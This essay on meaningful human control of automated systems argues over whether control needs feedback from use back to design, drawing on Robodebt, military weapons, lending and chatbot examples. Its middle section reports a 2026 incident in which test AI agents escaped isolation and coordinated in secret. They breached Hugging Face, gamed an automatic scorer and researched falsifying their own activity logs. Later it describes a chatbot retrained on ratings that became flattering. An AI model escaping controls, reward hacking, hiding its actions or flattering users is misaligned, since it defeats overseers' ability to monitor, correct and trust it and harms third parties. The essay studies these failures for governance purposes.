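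By then the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million, according to the judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021. Carney made his first ruling when the scheme had 32 of its 52 months left. If the debts had been spread evenly over those 52 months, about 270,000 people would have received their debts after that ruling. The real number may be quite different, because officials sent the letters in bursts.

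A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves while facing debts. It found that officials had shown little interest in whether the scheme was lawful, that some had acted dishonestly to hide its legal weakness, and that the departments had misled the Ombudsman. The government had also budgeted for more than a billion dollars in savings, so each false debt looked like progress towards that target.

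More monitoring or complaints would probably not have helped much, since the people who could stop the scheme had reasons to ignore the problems. Some of the Commission's 57 recommendations address this. The Commission recommended that the department bring important tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention, that the tribunal publish them, and that a separate body audit automated decisions.

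### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Warnings about Robodebt had to pass between departments, lawyers, a tribunal and ministers. In 2026, warnings did not reach the right people even within a single company that developed and ran the models and could have switched them off at any time.

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. It had cut the AI agents off from the internet and, in most cases, from one another. The agents bypassed both restrictions and in July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

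OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during training. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. Staff removed the access the agents had gained and resumed the tests on 7 July. A day later the agents were online and exchanging messages again. According to OpenAI's accompanying technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July and also downloaded four private code repositories.

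OpenAI did not know this. When Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Three days later an alert about activity on OpenAI's internal systems led its staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found the connection. The company told Hugging Face and disclosed the connection publicly the next day.

The team made its observation in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the June alert came two weeks before the attack. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board and of the significance of the agents' communication. The feedback loop was not closed, because the finding did not reach the people who decided whether to restart the tests.

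#### What the models learned in the meantime

OpenAI trained these models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for completing tasks. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software. It exploited a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original and received a high reward. Staff later searched the records of a training run that contributed to the research model and found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common as training went on. OpenAI concluded that rewards had reinforced the cheating and that this may have contributed to what the model did in July.

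Training kept feeding the results of the agents' behaviour back into the model, while the warnings that might have led someone to correct the rewards had no effect. Because the evidence is a rise over time rather than an experiment, it can't show how much of the behaviour came from the rewards. The tasks also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, some of which may be impossible, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

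#### Promised changes

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not used it on these tests. It now requires such monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. It has promised stronger isolation, rewards for models that stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and clearer rules about who must respond to a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In late August, the company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

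OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had refined its monitoring with this incident in view, so the result is weaker evidence about the next one, which OpenAI acknowledges may look different.

#### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research to investigate. Three researchers spent six days on site at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack.

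The report also explains the attack differently from OpenAI's summary, which describes agents looking for solutions online as a primary driver. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Hiding the answers better would therefore not stop a model that already has them from trying to fool the scorer.

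The investigation was narrow. OpenAI set the dates it covered, and almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. It did not cover the warnings in May, OpenAI's own investigation or OpenAI's planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. The data left out a small part of the agents' activity, and the transcripts were so long that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of why OpenAI let the tests continue.

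METR has since said that a fuller investigation would require the ability to run the models, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data and measure the effect, which could test whether the rewards caused the cheating. Fifteen state attorneys general have separately asked OpenAI for details, CyberScoop reports, and Alabama's has issued a subpoena.

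#### Whether the law required a report

A Californian official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached a similar but more tentative view in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The attack had injured nobody, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. That category excludes tests designed to provoke the deception, and they thought its catastrophic risk condition was the hardest to meet.

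Both judgements came before METR found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and had done so on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This finding makes deception easier to establish but doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk. OpenAI itself now wants California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

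How EU reporting rules apply is also disputed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the AI Act's reporting duty for the most capable models begins when a provider places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model. But GPT-5.6 Sol, now a public product, was also involved. The Act also exempts research and testing before release, though not testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how these rules apply to a model that leaves its test environment and affects real systems. Herbosch considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that by October the EU's AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic.

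A stricter deadline would have changed little in July, because OpenAI disclosed its part one day after discovering it. Some proposals for wider reporting would create a duty to report signals like those of May and June. Such a duty might have helped more, but only if someone at the company had recognised the signals for what they were.

### Where feedback cannot arrive

OpenAI had warnings it could have acted on. For some systems, warnings never come, or they come too late for anyone to change the system.

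A guided missile is used only once, and the explosion destroys whatever its sensors recorded. Those who fired it may never reach the site to learn who was there. Designers can still improve the next missile of the same type, but in peacetime they have only exercises to learn from, and in wartime they have very little time. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew. Ten days later another Patriot shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later observed that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a war with some 60 Patriot units, enough chances for misidentification that even a very rare error could be expected. An enemy also changes tactics, which can make a lesson from one month wrong the next.

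Very rare disasters pose a different problem because it takes so long to show that they are rare. By the rule of three, it would take 300 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that its annual chance is below 1%. Running 300 copies of a system for one year is not an adequate substitute if they share the same software, because one hidden fault could affect every copy at once. Even after a disaster, people may not learn fast enough to prevent another. The first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX did not lead to changes soon enough to prevent the second.

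Some harms happen often, but nobody can tell which individual cases the system caused. Suppose hiring software lowers an older applicant's chance of an interview from 10% to 8%. Among 1,000 older applicants, 920 get no interview, and 20 of them would have got one without the software. Neither the applicants nor the employer can tell which 20, so nobody has a specific case to report. Only someone who compares large groups can see the harm, and that requires data either from before the software was used or on applicants it did not assess.

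A developer that has published a model's weights may still learn of a fault and can release a better version, but it cannot make anyone switch to it. After the July attack, OpenAI could move its research model into restricted storage because it still controlled the weights. The AI Office can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model in serious cases, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), but no provider can recall copies that others have downloaded. Publishing weights also has an advantage for feedback, because a hospital with its own copy of a model can study a fault and correct it without waiting for the developer, though the correction protects only its own patients unless others adopt it.

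### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust from untarred roads.

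Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve this, so he advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. With such a decision, they would discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake would do little damage in the meantime, and they could reverse the decision without great expense. The formula for the cost of delay uses much the same quantities. A company that follows his advice might choose a slightly less accurate alert if it could learn about errors in a week and replace the software in a day.

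Legislators face a similar dilemma. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that laws passed too soon may entrench ineffective policies, while delay may expose society to serious risks. California's SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The state had first considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Eight members of Congress objected that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is defending his own bill while running for Congress, and nobody can know whether audits would have caught the warnings in time. The governor's office replies that SB 53 allows for updates as threats change. That is a fair answer to Collingridge's dilemma if the state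 learns enough to know when to update the law, but the first large incident fell outside the law's reporting rules.

The dilemma does not fit every case. Some problems are known, or could have been, from the start. The lawyers knew about the problem with Robodebt before it began, and any doctor could have told the alert's designers that beta blockers slow the pulse. Late change can also be easy, as when OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day. It is harder once people rely on a system, as with the hospitals that could not turn off their sepsis alerts for a study. Published weights are an extreme case, because the developer has complete control until release, when it knows least about how people will use the model, and almost no control afterwards.

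### Substitutes for feedback

Where experience from use is slow or missing, designers and regulators have several ways to make up for part of it.

Designers can use simulation instead of waiting for rare events, provided they can imagine those events. A simulator can present a driving system with thousands of stopped school buses in an afternoon, including situations too dangerous to stage with children. It can't supply a situation nobody thought to include, such as a remote assistant who tells the car that the bus's lights are off. Until the July attack, OpenAI didn't know it needed to test how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it. It then built such a test and found that the safeguards in its public products could reduce the rate of such attacks more than a hundredfold.

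Staged release limits the harm done while people wait for feedback, but it does not replace feedback. Suppose the alert company has ten hospitals with 100 patients a day each, and a new version raises misses from 2% to 3% at all of them. If every hospital gets the version at once, reviewers confirm the rise in 44 days, and the repair takes another 90. At ten extra misses a day, the total is 1,340 extra misses. If only one hospital gets it, confirmation takes 170 days, and at one extra miss a day the total is 260 by the time the repair is done. In either case, reviewers need 1,400 outcomes from 14,000 patients, among whom 140 extra misses occur. The difference comes from the 120 days spent waiting for outcomes, deciding and repairing, when nine hospitals are still using the old version. However, a small first stage will not reveal faults that appear only at scale, such as agents that begin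 to cooperate once enough of them are running.

Evidence from similar systems can show that a fault is possible, but it is a weaker guide to how common the fault is, because performance can vary between sites as much as it did for Epic's first sepsis model. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta reported further cases in which their own models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. A developer that reads about one of these incidents has good reason to search its own logs, even if its models are quite different.

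An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last without anyone defending it. The UN convention under which governments are discussing autonomous weapons also has rules for landmines scattered from aircraft or artillery. At least 90% of the mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must leave no more than one in 1,000 working after 120 days. This doesn't depend on anyone finding the mines or learning whom they have hurt. For software, permission to use a system could lapse unless someone renews it. If Robodebt had needed renewal after two years, a minister would have had to vouch for its legality in 2017, the year of Carney's ruling. But officials willing to ignore that ruling might have renewed the scheme too. A yearly expiry would also not help the second hospital, whose fault lasts 260 days, and an expiry date in a licence can't disable a copy of published weights.

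The power to stop a system can replace an explanation, since people can halt something harmful before they understand it. But stopping can also do harm or delay work. At the second hospital, the alert misses three of the five patients who fall dangerously ill each day but catches the other two, and switching it off might mean missing those as well. In OpenAI's tests, a pause would have meant losing some research time. The responders on 27 June could have recommended one but judged it unnecessary. Under the new 30-minute rule, the activity now stops unless someone can show that the alert is false. The rule may work less well if false alarms are common, since staff under pressure could start to rate alerts as less severe. It also depends on an alert arriving in time. Much of the intrusion at Hugging Face took place within 13 hours, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI learned of it a week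 later.

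## Whether control can stay meaningful without feedback to design

An expiry date or an off switch can limit the harm from an unrepaired fault, but whether people still control the system while the fault remains is a separate question. Several researchers include redesign in their accounts of human control, for different reasons.

### Accounts that include redesign

The most detailed account comes from TNO, a Dutch research institute. Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, describe control over a military AI system as four feedback loops that run at different speeds:

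- governance, in which legislators and others set laws, principles and permitted uses;
- design, in which users, engineers and lawyers decide what the people and the machine will each do, and turn values such as safety into specific requirements;
- development, in which engineers build and test the system and the organisation prepares its staff;
- operation, in which people set the system up for a mission, use it and review how it did.

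Decisions in the slower loops limit what people in the faster ones may do, and people in the faster loops report what they learn. Heijnen and colleagues give the example of a military base in a city, where attackers drive cars full of explosives at the gate. The commander has installed rapid-fire guns that shoot within a marked zone when a guard gives the order. Space is limited, so the base's own staff are sometimes in the zone, and a guard may also mistake an ordinary car for an attacker's.

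Suppose guards fire on two delivery vans in one month because the drivers sped up near the gate. Within a day, the commander can forbid use of the guns during delivery hours. Within weeks, engineers can change the guards' display to show which vehicles the base is expecting. It may take months to decide whether one guard should be able to identify a target alone, and years for a government to decide whether such guns belong in cities. If the commander never reports the two shootings, her ban during delivery hours will be the only change.

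Heijnen and colleagues want all four loops to run for as long as the system is in use. They argue that no method can guarantee that a system will behave responsibly in every situation, and that a system that stayed the same while its context changed would eventually violate the values people held by then. They also concede that governance often consists of one-off committees and debates, and that the openness their approach relies on is rare. The approach is a proposal that they are still trying out on realistic cases.

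Calvert makes updating one of nine principles for putting human control into practice. People evaluate a system in use, and updating changes the system based on what they find. Distal updating is the deliberate kind, such as a new version of the software or a training course for drivers. In proximal updating, a driver might learn from experience which situations the car handles badly. Calvert also expects a machine's own learning to improve control, but it may not, since a machine can learn the wrong thing.

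Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, starts from accountability, the obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can ask questions and pass judgement. She divides oversight into three periods, before, during and after a weapon's use, and in each she examines the technology, the people working with it and the institutions above them. She finds two gaps in the oversight of autonomous weapons, both during use: no independent institution oversees the weapon, and the operator has no continuing control over its specific actions.

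Verdiesen also finds that lessons often fail to reach the next mission's mandate. The UN or NATO writes the mandate, but the Dutch government reviews the mission for its own parliament, so those who learn the lessons don't draft the next mandate. Feedback is more direct within the armed forces, where officers more often adjust the rules for using force after reading reports of earlier attacks. She recommends feeding lessons back into the mandate as well.

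In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) adapt a method in which designers find out what the people affected by a technology value and turn the answers into technical requirements. They extend it to monitoring and redesign throughout the system's life, because a learning system can acquire unintended features and lose values its designers built in. Their discussion of smartphone apps for tracing Covid infections suggests another reason. Designers could deal with some privacy concerns in advance, for instance by storing data on the phone. But Dutch experts warned that such an app might make people feel safe and keep less distance, which designers can hardly predict without trying the app on real users.

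### What the original theory requires when things change

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already require a system to accommodate new moral reasons that arise when facts change. They say users have a duty to check whether a system responds to the "dynamic moral reasons" that apply to them on the spot. They also want people to be able to demonstrate and verify its responsiveness, but accept a reasonable threshold of reliability because no system responds correctly every time.

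How much redesign this demands depends on what counts as "the system". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include the human operators and the interfaces that support their decisions. The hospital's software alone cannot respond to the reason for treating patients on beta blockers differently. But if nurses know about the fault and examine every such patient by hand, the software and the nurses together can respond to it. If the company's designers also belong to the system, then revising the software is one way the system responds, and cutting the reporting route damages the system even before anyone needs a revision.

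The theory gives some support to the wide boundary, because it allows the relevant reasons to be those of designers and legislators. But the wide boundary alone can't settle whether meaningful control requires feedback to design, because a designer might influence a system only once, at the start.

### Three claims about the closed loop

People who say that human control needs a closed loop from use back to design may mean any of three things.

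- **The constitutive claim:** a closed loop is part of what control is, at every moment. A system without one is not under meaningful human control even on its first day, and even if it works perfectly.
- **The change claim:** people can control a system without a closed loop as long as conditions and values stay as the designers assumed. Once these change, control requires a loop.
- **The evidence claim:** a closed loop is never part of control. It is good evidence that people have control and a good means of keeping it, much as regular check-ups are good evidence of health and a good way to stay healthy, though a person can be healthy without them.

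A regulator who accepted the constitutive claim would refuse to permit any system without a working feedback loop. One who accepted the change claim would first ask how likely change is, and one who accepted only the evidence claim would let the provider prove its control in another way.

Heijnen and colleagues expect a static system to fail only eventually, so their reasons fit the change claim best. The same goes for Umbrello and van de Poel, who call for redesign when it is needed, though for them the change may come from the system's own learning. Calvert treats updating as a way to improve control, which is compatible with the evidence claim. Verdiesen comes closest to the constitutive claim because she wants oversight in every period, but she requires someone who can demand an explanation, and that person need not be able to change the design.

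### The argument from changing reasons

The case for necessity that rests on the tracking condition has six steps.

1. A system is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons, including new ones.
2. A fixed design responds only to differences that its inputs and rules can register.
3. At some point the world or people's values change in a way that its inputs and rules cannot register.
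4. From then on, the system behaves the same whether or not the new reason applies.
5. Only a change to the design can restore the response.
6. To make the right change, designers need experience from use.

A change in values can be harder to notice than a change in the world. Suppose a hospital decides that doctors should no longer rush to patients who are close to death and have refused intensive care. The alert still correctly predicts that these patients will become dangerously ill, so it still sends a team rushing to them. A complaint from a nurse or relative could reveal this problem, which a check on accuracy would miss.

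Step 5 is the weakest. The nurses who examine patients by hand restore the response without changing the design. But this takes time that the software was supposed to save, and it isn't possible when no one can step in as the software acts, or when the people nearby cannot see the relevant difference.

Step 6 is too strong, because designers can learn about a new reason from sources other than the system's use, such as a medical journal article about a drug or a newspaper report of a new law. Experience from use is harder to replace when someone has to check whether a design change has worked. For example, if a law forbids a lender to consider ethnicity, the designers can quickly delete that input. But as Umbrello and van de Poel point out, a postcode can stand in for ethnicity, so the designers can find out whether the lender's decisions follow the new rule only by examining those decisions.

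### The argument from outdated understanding

The other argument that feedback is necessary concerns the understanding that the tracing condition requires. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, bases control first on knowledge of the weapon, and lists an incomplete understanding of how it works among the things that undermine control. Such knowledge can go out of date when the conditions of use change. A designer may have learned from the first hospital that her alert catches four out of five dangerously ill patients, which was true at the time. At the second hospital, after the heart patients moved in, it catches two out of five, and she will go on believing the old figure unless someone tells her.

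A stronger version of the argument applies even when the alert works well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a test of knowledge from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. In their example, a television viewer leaves the room during a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final between the same players. The viewer returns, watches Federer serve for the match, switches off and concludes that Federer is this year's champion. Federer does go on to win, so the belief is true, but the viewer doesn't know it, because he would have believed the same if Federer had lost.

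Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply Nozick's test to systems that help people find out about the world. If the test also applies to what designers know about their own systems, a designer who gets no reports is in the viewer's position. She correctly believes that her alert works, but she would believe the same if it had got worse, because no report would have reached her. By Nozick's test, she therefore does not know that it works.

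This is probably the best argument for the constitutive claim, but it doesn't fully establish it. What the designer would believe if the alert were worse depends on what made it worse. If only a mistake in the original design could realistically have done so, her tests before release would have caught it, and she can know that the alert works without later reports. If new drugs, new patients or new laboratory equipment could also make it worse, tests before release are not enough. On this argument, feedback is therefore necessary wherever an unnoticed change is a realistic possibility, even if no change has happened.

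The claim about change should also be amended to say that control requires a closed loop as soon as conditions or values could realistically change without the responsible people noticing. A company can't wait for conditions to change before setting up a reporting route, because it would need that route to learn of the change.

One could resist this argument by asking less of the tracing condition, since "proper understanding" may not mean knowledge by Nozick's strict standard. Fischer and Ravizza, whose theory of responsibility underlies the condition, require that a person's view of her effects on the world be based on her evidence in an appropriate way. But old test results, which may be appropriate evidence about a steel bolt, are much poorer evidence about software whose accuracy depends on which patients a hospital admits.

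### Whether readiness to revise is enough

Suppose a company has staff who read every report and a manager with the authority and budget to make changes, but it has never revised its alert because no report has given it a reason to. Under Fischer and Ravizza's theory, this does not make the company unresponsive to reasons. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise the theory, responsiveness to reasons is a disposition of the process that actually leads to an act. The process must be able to recognise strong reasons and produce a different act in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, but those circumstances need never arise.

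*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) similarly describes tracking as a capacity. A system satisfies the tracking condition to the extent that it can vary with its controllers' reasons. Neither version of the condition sets a minimum number of revisions.

But the disposition has to belong to the actual process. A company may sincerely intend to fix any fault it hears about but have no way of hearing about faults, in which case its intentions are not part of the process that produces the alerts. Another company may receive and understand the reports but be unable to act on them, perhaps because nobody has the authority to delay a more profitable project. That company is like the person with a phobia, who sees the reason to act but cannot.

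A company that considers a report and decides against a change differs from one that ignores reports. A manager who leaves a fault in place because the repair would prevent some misses but cause a larger number of false alarms has responded to reasons, even if she weighed them badly. Outsiders may find it hard to tell the two companies apart, since neither has changed anything. A written explanation of each decision would help.

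Unused readiness is also hard to verify. The company can hold drills, sending invented fault reports through the ordinary channels and checking whether each one reaches a designer who proposes a sensible change. As with rare harms, a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. A process that loses a quarter of all reports could still pass ten drills out of ten, and the company would need 59 successes without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the process loses fewer than 5%. A few drills can therefore reveal that a route is blocked, but not that it is reliable. Drills also test only for faults that somebody was able to invent.

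### Objections and replies

#### A stable system may need no revision

In a TNO position paper, *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023) accept that a set of rules may be enough for a fairly predictable system in a bounded setting. They suggest Goalkeeper, an automatic gun that defends Dutch warships at close range, as a possible example. Revising such a system without a reason would only create chances for new mistakes.

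Even so, Elands and colleagues want people to repeat the loops throughout the system's life and to recheck it periodically after approval. Their caution is reasonable, because a setting can stop being bounded even if the weapon doesn't change. But checking the setting requires much less than a full closed loop. If the designers can list the conditions a system depends on, and its users can see when one no longer holds, it may be enough for someone to check those conditions regularly and have the authority to withdraw the system.

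#### The power to stop may suffice

An off switch lets a person stop a system whatever its design, but it doesn't make the system respond to reasons, as another example from Elands and colleagues illustrates. Refugees are walking towards a UN compound while dozens of small drones armed with grenades approach it. The commander has been using video from her own drone to shoot down only those that are not above the refugees. Then she loses the video. If she keeps shooting, she may kill refugees, and if she stops, the grenades will hit the compound, where the first refugees will soon arrive. She can also switch the defence to a fully automatic mode, which still receives information from her drone and avoids targets above people but is less accurate than a skilled operator.

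She chooses the automatic mode, which she has only because designers foresaw the need for it. With only an off switch, she could have chosen which people to put at risk, but she could not have made the defence distinguish between the drones.

The person with the off switch also has to know when to use it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) notes that involving a person does not guarantee that the person is effective, particularly when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. To decide well, that person needs someone to notice and report faults, and both of these are early stages of the same feedback loop. The objection is strongest when people can easily do without the system, as with an optional feature. In that case, the power to stop it and reports of what goes wrong may give people all the control they need.

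#### Responsibility for one act depends on what people knew then

A designer who tested her alert carefully in January acted on the evidence she had. If a new drug makes the alert unreliable in June, a report in July can't change whether she was to blame for releasing it. Someone who judges each act separately may conclude that later feedback is irrelevant to responsibility, and therefore to control.

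This is right about the release in January, but the alert keeps scoring patients every morning, and by July the company is also responsible for leaving it in use. Verdiesen quotes the political philosopher Robert Goodin on what it takes to "see to it" that something happens. The responsible person must be satisfied that some process will bring it about, check from time to time that the process still works, and alter or replace it if it doesn't. By that standard, a company responsible for an alert has a continuing duty to find out how it performs.

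Ignorance may not excuse the company either. Like the drunk driver, a manager who chose not to collect reports may be responsible for what follows from that choice. But this reply creates its own difficulty, because if people can trace the harm to her decision, at least one kind of responsibility remains without a closed loop.

In an example from Fischer and Ravizza, a person knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin. He has to accept that others will hold him accountable for the outcome, because he knew how the coin worked, but the coin does not respond to the reasons for either choice. The manager who knowingly runs her alert without reports may likewise be accountable, although the alert no longer responds to reasons as it should. Meaningful human control requires both accountability and responsiveness to reasons, so the fact that someone is accountable does not show that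 people have control.

#### A loop can reduce control

Umbrello and van de Poel describe an imaginary tax department that uses a neural network to pick out tax returns to investigate. The department feeds the results of past investigations back into the network, which learns to select the returns most likely to reveal fraud. The network's designers have removed ethnicity and postcodes from the inputs, but it may still learn a biased rule that nobody wrote or foresaw, and that officials can't discover by inspecting the network. Without this feedback, the network would at least have stayed as it was when its designers examined it.

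A loop can also change a system faster than people can come to understand it. Suppose staff need R days after each release to study how the new version behaves, and a new version appears every T days. The share of time during which they understand the version in use is

1 − R/T,

or zero if R is as long as T or longer. If the study takes 30 days, staff understand the version in use 92% of the time with one release a year, half of the time with a release every 60 days, and never with a release every 30 days or less. They could study each version before release instead. They would then understand every version in use, but each improvement would arrive 30 days later.

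This objection refutes any theory that more feedback always means more control, but it does not show that people can do without feedback. Umbrello and van de Poel's remedies include making the network optimise for fairness as well as for finding fraud, and having people monitor it and redesign it when necessary. They address the danger of a feedback loop inside the machine by adding a slower one that people direct. Calvert's category of proximal updating covers both a driver who learns when to take the wheel and software that rewrites itself, so updating does not by itself show that anyone has more control.

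### The three claims tested on three cases

The claims lead to different conclusions about a fixed gun on a warship, a lending model whose applicants change, and a chatbot that its provider retrains on users' ratings. The amended change claim, used here, requires a feedback loop wherever an important change could realistically go unnoticed.

| Claim | Fixed naval gun | Lending model | Chatbot retrained on ratings |
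|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutive: a loop is always part of control | Fails | Not refuted, but possible change already explains the need | Not refuted, but retraining already explains the need |
| Change: a loop is needed where change could go unnoticed | Survives; no loop needed while the setting stays bounded | Survives; loop needed from release | Survives; loop directed by people needed from the first retraining |
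| Evidence: a loop is only evidence of control and a means to it | Survives while the setting stays bounded | Fails | Fails |

#### A fixed defensive weapon

Suppose a warship's gun, once the captain has switched it on, fires at anything that flies towards the ship below 100 metres at more than 200 metres a second. Where the ship patrols, only a missile would do that. The captain and the designers can both state the rule and its limits. The gun would not fire at a slow helicopter approaching the ship. The navy has not changed the rule for ten years, and no report about the gun has ever reached its designers.

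It is hard to see what control is missing, so the constitutive claim fails. A defender might reply that the captain's knowledge of the ship's position and the technicians' servicing of the gun together form a kind of loop. But if ordinary seamanship and maintenance count as feedback to design, almost every system has it, and the claim becomes nearly trivial.

Then an enemy starts to use drones that fly at 50 metres a second. The gun doesn't fire at them even when it is on. The crew can shoot at a few by hand but may not keep up with dozens at once. Someone has to change the rule, and the designers need reports of the encounters to choose a new one that doesn't also make the gun fire at helicopters. The change claim therefore still holds. If the problem were instead allied jets practising low approaches over the same waters, the captain could switch the gun off during exercises, but the ship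 would have no defence against missiles in the meantime.

The guns at the city base need a feedback loop from the start because the situations they might face were never limited. Civilians drive past every day, and attackers who learn that guards shoot at accelerating cars may approach slowly instead. Two weapons with similar mechanisms can therefore have different requirements depending on where people put them.

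While the naval gun's setting stays the same, a feedback loop would at most provide a little evidence that the gun is under control. A defensive gun may never fire at a real missile during its service, so the navy would learn more from test firings.

#### A lending model in a changing population

Suppose a lender grants a loan if its model puts the applicant's chance of default below 10%. The model treats every change of employer as a sign of trouble, which was sensible when most applicants had permanent jobs. In the model's first year, 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants are freelancers. The model gives 300 of them a 15% chance of default, so the lender refuses them, although only 6% of the 300 would default. By the lender's standard, all 300 should have received loans. Five years later, 4,000 of the 10,000 applicants are freelancers, and if the model still treats them the same way, the lender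 wrongly refuses 1,200 people a year.

The lender's accounts do not show this, because they cover only people who received a loan, and those people default about as often as the model predicted. If the lender sent the designers only its records of defaults, the feedback loop would leave this fault in place.

As a remedy, the lender could lend to 200 of the refused freelancers, chosen at random. The model predicts 30 defaults among them, but only about 12 would occur. The lender would have to wait for the loans to fall due and would lose some money on the defaults, but it would learn that the model overestimates the risk of lending to these freelancers, which no amount of data on its existing customers could show.

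The evidence claim fails in the lender's case because information about how applicants actually fare is part of the process that control requires. A supporter of the claim could reply that the lender lacks accurate predictions, and that a loop is just one way to get them. If a designer guessed the right correction, the model would treat freelancers properly without any feedback. But she would be right by luck, like the viewer who was right about Federer, and she would have made the same guess if freelancers had turned out to be worse risks than the model predicted. The lender's behaviour would match the relevant reasons this year without responding to them. Information about how applicants fare would make the correction depend on the facts.

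The lender needs this information from the day of release, since the kinds of people who apply can change in any year and its own accounts may not show the change. The constitutive claim, that control always includes a feedback loop, would in practice lead to the same demand. But the lender needs the information because a change could go unnoticed, so the lending case gives that claim no independent support.

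#### A chatbot retrained on ratings

Suppose a provider retrains its chatbot every week on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A script collects the clicks, trains a new version, and releases it if its ratings are no lower than before. Experience from use changes the design, and the script checks the result in use, but nobody at the company has to look at what changed. If the chatbot becomes more flattering, its ratings may rise, and the fault would then pass the check that should catch it. When something similar happened to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI's staff had to withdraw the update.

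In Calvert's terms, the chatbot has proximal updating every week, but it lacks a full closed loop, in which the experience reaches people and they decide what to do about it. Such a loop is necessary from the first retraining onwards, because each new version can make the staff's understanding of the last one obsolete. The provider's own retraining procedure causes this change, even if the users and their questions stay the same.

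This case also weakens the evidence claim most. A provider could cite 52 updates a year and high ratings as proof that it listens to users, but a chatbot that had learned to please users with false answers could have both. The number of revisions is therefore weak evidence of control. The provider would give better evidence by naming faults that its staff had found through some signal other than the ratings, and explaining what they changed in response.

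The provider might instead stop retraining and keep one version. Control would probably improve at first, because staff could study a chatbot that was no longer changing. But users would ask new questions, and some correct answers, such as those about housing benefit, would become wrong when the rules changed. To keep the chatbot in use, the provider would eventually have to revise it, but it could do so more slowly, with staff reading conversations and reconsidering the reward before each round. If staff needed 30 days to study each version before release, and studied one at a time, the provider could release about 12 versions a year instead of 52, and users would experience some known faults for a month longer.
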